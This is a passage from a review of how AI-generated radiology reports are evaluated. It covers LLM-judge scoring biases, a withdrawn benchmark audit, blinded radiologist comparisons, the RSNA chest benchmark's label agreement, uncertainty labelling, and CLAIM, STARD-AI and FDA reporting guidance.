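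FineRadScore, one of the two measures that use a language model, can penalise the first model more heavily. It finds the fewest line-by-line corrections that would turn the generated report into the original, and grades the severity of each from 1 to 4. The sentence about the heart counts as a line to delete. *ReXrank* uses the worst grade as the score for the whole report, so one correct sentence can determine that score.

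Radiologists are more lenient about additions. For *RadMatch* (2026), four board-certified radiologists graded reports containing planted errors, all meant to be clinically significant. They rated 71% of the added findings as insignificant. A measure that treats every addition as a serious error is therefore too harsh, even when the added finding is false.

Language models used as judges detect added findings better than missing ones. Bologna and colleagues planted one to three errors in reports and asked the judges to count them. The judges found most of the invented findings but undercounted omissions when a report was missing more than one finding. This may favour models that write short reports, because a judge penalises a model for reporting a finding that the radiologist left out but may overlook a finding that the model left out. Bologna and colleagues chose the best judges by how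 well their scores tracked those of human experts, who also compared text with text. They suggest judging reports against the image in future work.

A system that agrees well with one hospital's reports can also agree poorly with another's. *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reached an F1 of 0.483 on findings extracted from MIMIC-CXR reports, the best of the systems compared. It scored 0.202 on an Indiana collection and 0.071 on 22 examinations from a local hospital. Two physicians reviewed the generated reports for those 22 examinations and found unsupported comparisons with earlier studies in 9 of the system's reports and 20 of the baseline's. Scoring against the original reports can reward such comparisons. For example, one generated report in the paper contains "Hilar contours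 are stable", which matches the original almost word for word.

Scores of this kind can rank systems by how closely their reports match those of a hospital's radiologists, but they can't show that a system reports as accurately as a radiologist, because the radiologist's original report gets a perfect score by definition.

### A benchmark whose claims its author withdrew

*Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (Kozłowski, 2026) re-examines a pilot that compared five model families, each with two sets of instructions, on 30 imaging studies from MIMIC-CXR. The pilot ranked the models and concluded that one set of instructions reduced hallucinations. Kozłowski withdrew both claims.

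Some of the reasons were faults in the software. All 60 requests to Claude models used a third set of instructions instead of the two being compared, so that comparison never took place for those models. Four films reached the models with black and white reversed. The statistical test removed missing answers separately for each model and then paired the remaining answers by position, so it compared different findings on different films. Kozłowski could correct the calculations but could not recover the missing comparison of instructions.

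The other reason applies to many benchmarks whose software worked. The pilot used a language model to extract findings from the generated reports, compared them with labels that a program had extracted from the original reports, and called any mismatch a hallucination. Kozłowski points out that this measures agreement between two automatic readings of text. It cannot show whether the film supports a finding, whether the radiologist left one out, or whether the extraction went wrong.

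The reference labels for the 30 studies contained 38 positives, ten of which were "No Finding", leaving 28 abnormalities. The ten combinations of model and instructions produced 551 false positives, an average of about 55 each, or roughly twice the number of abnormalities in the reference. Many of these were surely invented, but some may have been real findings that the radiologists saw no need to mention. No one checked the films to find out.

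The direction of the results also depended on how labels were handled. Leaving out "No Finding" reversed the apparent effect of the instructions for one model family, and counting "uncertain" as present reversed it for another.

### Radiologists judging reports without knowing who wrote them

The alternative is to show a radiologist the image and a report, without saying who wrote it, and ask what is wrong with the report. The radiologist then judges the original report in the same way as the generated one.

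A team from Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic trained MAIRA-X on 3.1 million chest X-ray studies from Mayo and designed it to take a patient's earlier studies into account. In *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting*, nine radiologists reviewed 600 studies without knowing which reports were generated. They found critical errors in 3.0% of the original reports and 4.6% of the generated ones. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) gives confidence intervals for the same evaluation that barely overlap (2.3% to 3.9% and 3.6% to 5.6%). The team calls the rates comparable, but the generated reports probably contain more critical errors, by about 50%.

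Results were more mixed for emergency patients. In *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025), three thoracic radiologists rated reports on 478 patients, most of whom had a chest CT on the same day. They judged 74.3% of the reports written by radiologists clinically acceptable, compared with 84.5% for the best model and 41.1% to 71.4% for the other four. Under a stricter criterion, the rates were 43.5% for the radiologists' reports and 58.2% for the best model's.

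In this comparison, the model beat the original reports, which were not used as the answer key, so its lead can't come from imitating them. This is the best evidence in this group that a model can outperform routine reporting. But patients who need a CT on the same day are harder cases than most, and only three readers set the standard. These readers also rejected a quarter of the original reports, which is a reason for caution about using such reports as an answer key.

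Other studies outside that setting favour the physicians. In *MRI2Rep* (2026), two radiologists judged the reports for 100 liver MRI scans, 40 generated and 60 original, from the images alone. In *A multiview video–text model detects obstructive coronary stenosis*, two readers rated reports on angiograms, which are X-ray films of the heart's arteries. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, describes a large chest radiograph study with 8,580 ratings of each kind of report. The table gives the share of reports that the raters rejected or in which they found a critical error.

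| Study | Measure | Original reports | Generated reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* | Critical error | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* | Not clinically acceptable | 25.7% | 15.5% to 58.9% (five models) |
| Chest radiograph study in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* | Not accepted | 26.7% | 29.5% |
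| *MRI2Rep* | Not accepted, by each reader | 5% and 0% | 25% and 30% |
| *A multiview video–text model detects obstructive coronary stenosis* | Unacceptable | 12% | 24% |

The rates for original reports range from 0% to 27%, mostly because the teams asked different questions. Critical errors are much rarer than things a specialist would want to change. The rates can be compared within a row but not between rows.

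In the large chest radiograph study, raters marked missing findings in 17.8% of the radiologists' reports and 18.5% of the generated ones, and false findings in 9.7% and 11.3%, respectively. In the angiography study, readers flagged an invented finding about as often in the physicians' reports (14%) as in the model's (17%), and the model's unacceptable reports nearly always omitted a serious narrowing near the start of an artery. Some of the physicians' "invented" findings may have come from information the readers didn't have.

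Two other comparisons are harder to evaluate. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* covers a Korean study in which seven thoracic radiologists rated reports generated by a model trained on 8.8 million reports. They found the generated reports about as acceptable as those written by radiologists. In *Can AI write reports like a radiologist?*, raters preferred radiologists' reports on MRI scans of the lower spine to generated ones, but the raters scored qualities such as clarity and did not count errors.

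A different kind of test compares the original report with a separate expert reading. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* cites a multicentre study by Plesner and colleagues, in which a program identified 99.1% of abnormal films, compared with 72.3% for the routine reports. The team had set up the program to clear films it judged normal, a task in which missing an abnormality is worse than raising a false alarm, so the 99.1% does not show that it read films better overall. The 72.3% is in line with the omissions that image readers found at Stanford and Cambridge.

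Blind comparisons are more reliable when the raters agree. In *TransXplainRRG* (2026), two radiologists graded the same generated chest reports and gave the same grade in 55% of cases, with a kappa of 0.30. *MRI2Rep* reports a kappa of 0.97 for its two readers, which can't be right, because their acceptance rates differ by at least five reports out of 100, which alone would keep kappa below 0.93. With disagreement on this scale, a gap as small as that between 70.5% and 73.3% acceptance depends heavily on who did the rating, but a gap of 20 points or more, as for the liver scans, does not.

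## What would a sounder reference standard require?

When radiologists judge the images directly, the resulting labels depend on who the radiologists are, what information they have and how the researchers combine their opinions, and no method settles every question.

| Source of the answers | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One reader looking at the image | What a trained person sees | Whether colleagues would agree |
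| Majority of several readers | What most trained readers see | Anything that most of them miss or that the image doesn't show |
| Discussion until the readers agree | Whether a disagreement came from a slip or from different definitions | Whether the most senior reader decided the outcome |
| Another test, such as CT, biopsy or follow-up | Whether the patient had the disease | Whether the disease was visible on the original image |
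| The routine report | What the radiologist thought worth telling the clinician | Findings that the radiologist left out |

Majority voting reduces errors that readers make independently. If three readers are each right 85% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right 94% of the time (0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15). But if each reader independently notices a subtle finding only 40% of the time, the majority notices it 35% of the time, so a panel can omit more than a single reader does. Counting the finding whenever any of the three marks it would catch it 78% of the time, but would also produce more false alarms.

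Discussion can correct slips that a vote would miss, but it can also hide how much the readers disagreed. For example, a paper that reported only the final atelectasis labels from the Cambridge study would not show that one consultant had marked nearly four times as many cases as the other.

A CT scan or biopsy is better evidence about the patient, but it exists only for patients whose clinicians ordered it. Suppose 100 patients have a lung nodule and a model finds 80 of the nodules, a sensitivity of 80%. Clinicians order CT for 60 of these patients, mostly those with obvious nodules, and the model found 57 of those 60. Measured only on the CT-confirmed cases, its sensitivity is 95%. The US Food and Drug Administration warns of this "verification bias" in its guidance *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022). It adds that the reference standard is incomplete if nobody follows up the patients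 whom the first examination cleared.

CT also shows nodules that no one could see on a radiograph. Counting those as misses is right when measuring how well radiographs detect cancer, but unfair when measuring how well a model reads them.

### The RSNA chest benchmark

In January 2026, the RSNA published a benchmark that combines report-derived labels with a panel (Wei, Flanders and colleagues, *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*). The team started from 13,735 unreleased chest radiograph studies with reports. GPT-4o listed the abnormal findings in each report, and a smaller language model matched them to 12 labels. The team then selected 1,000 studies with at least one label each.

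Seventeen chest radiologists from ten institutions in four countries checked the labels, with three reviewing each study. They saw the images and the suggested labels, but not the report or one another's answers. For each list of labels they chose "Agree All", "Agree Mostly" or "Disagree", and could add a note. The team expected this to be faster than labelling from scratch and to reduce omissions. The radiologists did not use "Agree Mostly" and "Disagree" consistently, so the team merged them.

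In 619 of the 1,000 studies, at least two of the three radiologists did not fully accept the list. One bad label is enough to keep a list of three from being fully accepted, so this doesn't mean that 62% of the labels were wrong.

The team kept the 381 studies on which at least two radiologists had chosen "Agree All". They selected 200 of these, taking all 123 with a less common finding and the 77 others with the most labels. They released 100, and RSNA is withholding the other 100 to test models itself.

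A report and at least two image readers therefore support each list in the benchmark, which makes a wrong label much less likely than in the older datasets. But the filter also removed the studies in which the report was wrong or incomplete, and many of those on which radiologists differ. The benchmark therefore lacks many of the difficult cases that Wei and colleagues describe as valuable for testing models. Every study has at least one of the 12 findings, so the benchmark cannot show how often a model reports disease on a normal film.

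To measure agreement on single findings, the team had GPT-4o turn the radiologists' notes into corrected lists. They could build a majority list for 681 studies, and they compared each radiologist with it.

| Finding | Kappa | Share of studies with the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Hiatal hernia | 0.809 | 1.7% |
| Lung mass | 0.801 | 3.3% |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.759 | 46.0% |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 0.759 | 5.5% |
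| Pleural effusion | 0.756 | 45.5% |
| Pneumothorax | 0.753 | 1.8% |
| Interstitial opacity (fine lines or a net-like pattern) | 0.746 | 23.0% |
| Pleural thickening | 0.744 | 4.8% |
| Lung nodule | 0.709 | 4.9% |
| Aneurysm | 0.651 | 2.5% |
| Lymphadenopathy | 0.634 | 1.3% |
| Airspace opacity (whitish areas where fluid or other material fills the lung) | 0.484 | 84.6% |

Wei and colleagues report that most findings other than airspace opacity scored above 0.75, with a range of 0.744 to 0.809. In the full results, six of the other 11 findings scored above 0.75, and three scored below 0.744.

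The figures are also inflated, because each radiologist's own vote counts towards the majority. If three readers answered by tossing coins, each would be in the minority only when the other two both gave the opposite answer, which happens a quarter of the time. Each would therefore match the majority 75% of the time, giving a kappa of (0.75 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.50. For a finding that the majority marks in 85% of studies, random answers give a kappa of about 0.43. The comparison is rough because some radiologists left no notes, but the kappa of 0.484 for airspace opacity is hardly better than guessing.

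The same problem affects the kappa of 0.622 for accepting or rejecting a whole list. When three readers split two to one, one of the three disagrees with the majority, but two of the three pairs of readers disagree. Two readers therefore disagree twice as often as a reader and the majority do. The published figures imply that a reader differed from the majority about 18% of the time, so two readers differed about 36% of the time, against 48% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.25. With agreement this low, some of the 381 studies probably passed because two readers happened to accept a doubtful list.

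### Could the suggestions steer the readers?

All three radiologists saw the same suggested list, so a mistake in it could bias them all in the same direction. If each would notice a faint nodule 70% of the time without a list, but only 50% of the time when checking a list that omits it, a majority would notice it 50% of the time instead of 78%. The format may add to the effect, since accepting the list took one click and adding a finding meant typing a note.

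*Inequity in imaging*, a statement from a subcommittee of the European Society of Radiology, cites studies in which incorrect AI output led radiologists to make wrong decisions about mammograms, lung nodules and chest radiographs.

The RSNA radiologists rejected most of the lists, so they clearly did not simply accept what they saw. But this does not show what they would have marked on their own. Wei and colleagues argue that the suggestions should not reduce accuracy because three radiologists verify every study, but they did not test this. A simple test would be to have other radiologists label a sample of the same films without suggestions. Any effect of the suggestions would move the answers towards the reports, which would favour models trained on reports.

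### Recording doubt separately from silence

Image readers also need a way to record doubt, and anyone labelling report text must distinguish findings described as uncertain from findings left unmentioned. Jiang and colleagues developed a scheme for this in CLEAR, their system for scoring generated reports. The hand labels in MIMIC-CXR-JPG allow four values: positive, negative, uncertain and unmentioned. Radiologists who tried these values found that "unmentioned" overlaps with "negative", because a phrase like "lungs are clear" rules out several findings without naming them. Cautious radiologists also chose "uncertain" where others chose "positive".

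In the new scheme, the radiologist rates each finding on a five-step scale from "confidently absent" to "confidently present" and records whether the report explicitly mentions it. The first five rows of the table use the team's own examples, and the last two apply the scheme to cases where the old labels fail.

| Text in the report | Finding | Certainty | Mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No pneumothorax" | Pneumothorax | Confidently absent | Yes |
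| "Heart size is normal though increased" | Cardiomegaly | Likely absent | Yes |
| "The cardiac contours are stable" | Cardiomegaly | Neutral | Yes |
| "Likely reflecting compressive atelectasis" | Atelectasis | Likely present | Yes |
| "A small right pleural effusion" | Pleural effusion | Confidently present | Yes |
| "Lungs are clear" | Consolidation | Confidently or likely absent | No |
| Nothing about the heart | Cardiomegaly | Neutral | No |

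Converting "unmentioned" to "absent" would erase the difference between the last two rows.

Three radiologists used the scheme to label 13 findings in each of 100 MIMIC-CXR reports. The team then merged the five steps into positive, negative and unclear, and took a majority vote. This left 32 of the 1,300 labels undecided, presumably because each radiologist had chosen a different value. The radiologists settled those by discussion.

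Software had difficulty identifying absent findings from reports. Averaged over the 13 findings, F1 for this task was 0.522 for the CheXpert rules, 0.498 for CheXbert and 0.476 for GPT-4o without examples. An open language model given five worked examples reached 0.744, probably because the examples showed how radiologists interpret stock phrases.

Jiang and colleagues use the "mentioned" answer only to check labelling quality and leave it out of the final labels, so developers who receive those labels can't tell an explicit denial from an inferred one. The scheme also describes only the text, but a panel reading images could use the same five steps, which would let researchers score clear and doubtful cases separately.

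### The case for reports

The radiologist who wrote the report knew why the patient had come, could open earlier scans and was responsible for the result. As the hypothetical edema example showed, that context can reverse the sensible answer for the same film. A panel without it may be the best judge of what a single film shows, but worse than the reporting radiologist at judging what the patient has. Wei and colleagues list their panel's lack of clinical information as a limitation.

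Panels also work under artificial conditions. The FDA notes that radiologists in tests of detection software may read differently when they know that no patient's care depends on their answers, or once they notice that disease is more common in the study than in practice. Panel members are in the same position. In the RSNA project, every film came with at least one suggested abnormality.

Reports from a large hospital reflect the habits of many radiologists, whereas a panel of three applies its own thresholds to every image. RSNA limited each radiologist to 300 studies to reduce the influence of any one reader's thresholds.

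Peer reviewers find clear reading errors in only a few percent of reports, so a report that a finding is present is fairly good evidence that the patient has it, even when a panel can't see it. When a report doesn't mention a finding, that is much weaker evidence that the patient doesn't have it.

### Designs that use both

The most common compromise is to train on reports and test on images that experts have read. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2018) did this in *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis*, training a classifier, CheXNeXt, on the report-derived labels of ChestX-ray14. They tested it on 420 images, using the majority vote of three chest specialists as the reference standard. Nine other radiologists read the same images for comparison.

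CheXNeXt had a higher AUC than the nine radiologists on atelectasis (0.862 against 0.808) and did not differ significantly from them on ten findings. The radiologists did better on cardiomegaly, hiatal hernia and emphysema. The largest gap was on emphysema, where the radiologists scored 0.911 and CheXNeXt scored 0.704. Oakden-Rayner found that most of the dataset's emphysema labels were for air under the skin, which is a likely reason for the gap. If CheXNeXt had been tested against the dataset's own labels, repeating that mistake would probably have raised its score.

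Rajpurkar and colleagues tried to repair the training labels by training a first set of models and adding a positive label wherever these models predicted a finding that the original label lacked. They never removed positive labels, so this step could restore omitted findings but left the false emphysema labels in place.

The design still has weaknesses. The panel, the nine radiologists and the classifier all worked without patient information. The team also used the original labels to choose the 420 images, so that each finding appeared at least 50 times. Findings that the reports had omitted therefore entered the test only by chance. Such selection is hard to avoid for rare findings. Measuring a sensitivity of about 80% to within ten points takes some 60 positive images. At a prevalence of 2%, finding that many takes about 3,000 unselected images, or 9,000 readings by a panel of three.

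Experts could save time by reviewing only the images on which the model and the report disagree, but this can overstate the model's accuracy. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, correcting the 196 disagreements would raise measured accuracy from 0.804 to 0.912, slightly above the true 0.90, because the 12 patients on whom both were wrong would stay uncorrected. A model that copied the labels would have no disagreements to review and would keep its score of 1.00. Experts therefore also need to review a random sample of the cases on which the model and the report agree.

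A panel can also receive the clinical information that the reporting radiologist had. Because readers can't forget a report once they have seen it, they could first record what the film shows on its own, then open the history, earlier scans and report, and record what they think the patient has. A model that receives one film should be scored against the first set of answers, and a model that also receives the history and earlier scans against the second. Researchers can compare the two sets to see which answers needed context. This requires the panel to read every study twice.

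### What guidelines and regulators expect

Two reporting guidelines, CLAIM and STARD-AI, cover studies of this kind. Tejani and colleagues updated CLAIM in 2024 with a panel of 72 experts. STARD-AI extends an older standard for reporting diagnostic accuracy. Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues (2025) consulted more than 240 people before presenting it in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. The wording below comes from *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*. The FDA's 2022 guidance is not binding and applies to software that marks possible abnormalities on scans.

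| What to describe | CLAIM 2024 | STARD-AI | FDA guidance, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of standard | Reasons, alternatives, likely errors and biases | Reasons, if alternatives exist | Reasons, and whether it rests on another device, a clinical test, follow-up or clinicians' readings |
| People who set the answers | Number, qualifications, instructions | Experience, background, and whether they worked during care or afterwards | Number, qualifications, experience, instructions |
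| Information they had | No separate item | Clinical information and the model's results | All clinical information they used |
| Disagreement and doubt | Variability between readers and how the team resolved it | How the team handled indeterminate results | How the team combined readings and allowed for inconsistency |
| Labels that software took from reports | Whether and how | No separate item | No separate item |

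The STARD-AI item on who annotated the data applies directly to physician reports, because a report is written during the patient's care and a panel reading is done afterwards. *AUDIT-AI*, a protocol for testing software that detects AI-written text, lists the item as new in its annotated checklist.

Neither guideline has an item on unmentioned findings, but both have one on missing data. Under CLAIM, authors should explain how they replaced missing values and what bias this may cause. Labeling an unmentioned finding "absent" is one such replacement.

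The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on devices that use AI defines a reference standard as "the best available representative truth" about each patient's condition. The agency recommends that companies describe the uncertainty in their standard, how they handled equivocal cases, and how much clinicians' judgments varied. It also recommends that annotators work without knowing one another's decisions, and it generally expects test data to come from sites that did not supply the development data.

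The 2022 FDA guidance also covers problems common in public benchmarks. The clinicians who set the answers should not be the ones whose reading the study measures. The FDA discourages companies from testing repeatedly on the same cases, because developers can unintentionally tune a model to them. RSNA's held-back half offers some protection against this.

These are mostly requirements to describe the reference standard. None sets a maximum error rate for labels or requires researchers to compare report-derived labels with the images. Compliance is also patchy. *Assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) reporting methodology in glioma MRI studies* found that 138 brain tumour studies from 2018 to 2021 met an average of 20 of the 42 items in the original CLAIM, and that ground truth was among the weak areas.

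### What a paper should disclose about its answer key

- **Source.** Did the answers come from reports, image readers or another test? For reports, which sections did the labeler read, and which labeler was it?
- **Silence and doubt.** How many findings were unmentioned or uncertain, and what did the developers convert them to?
- **Errors against the image.** On a sample that experts read, how often did the labels miss each finding, and how often did they record one that the experts did not see?
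- **Readers.** How many were there, how experienced were they, and did they see the history, earlier scans, the report or software suggestions?
- **Agreement.** How often did two individual readers agree on each finding before any vote or discussion?
- **Selection.** How did the team choose the test images, and did it drop any because readers disagreed?
- **Overlap.** Did the model train on reports from the same hospital, or on labels from the same labeler?
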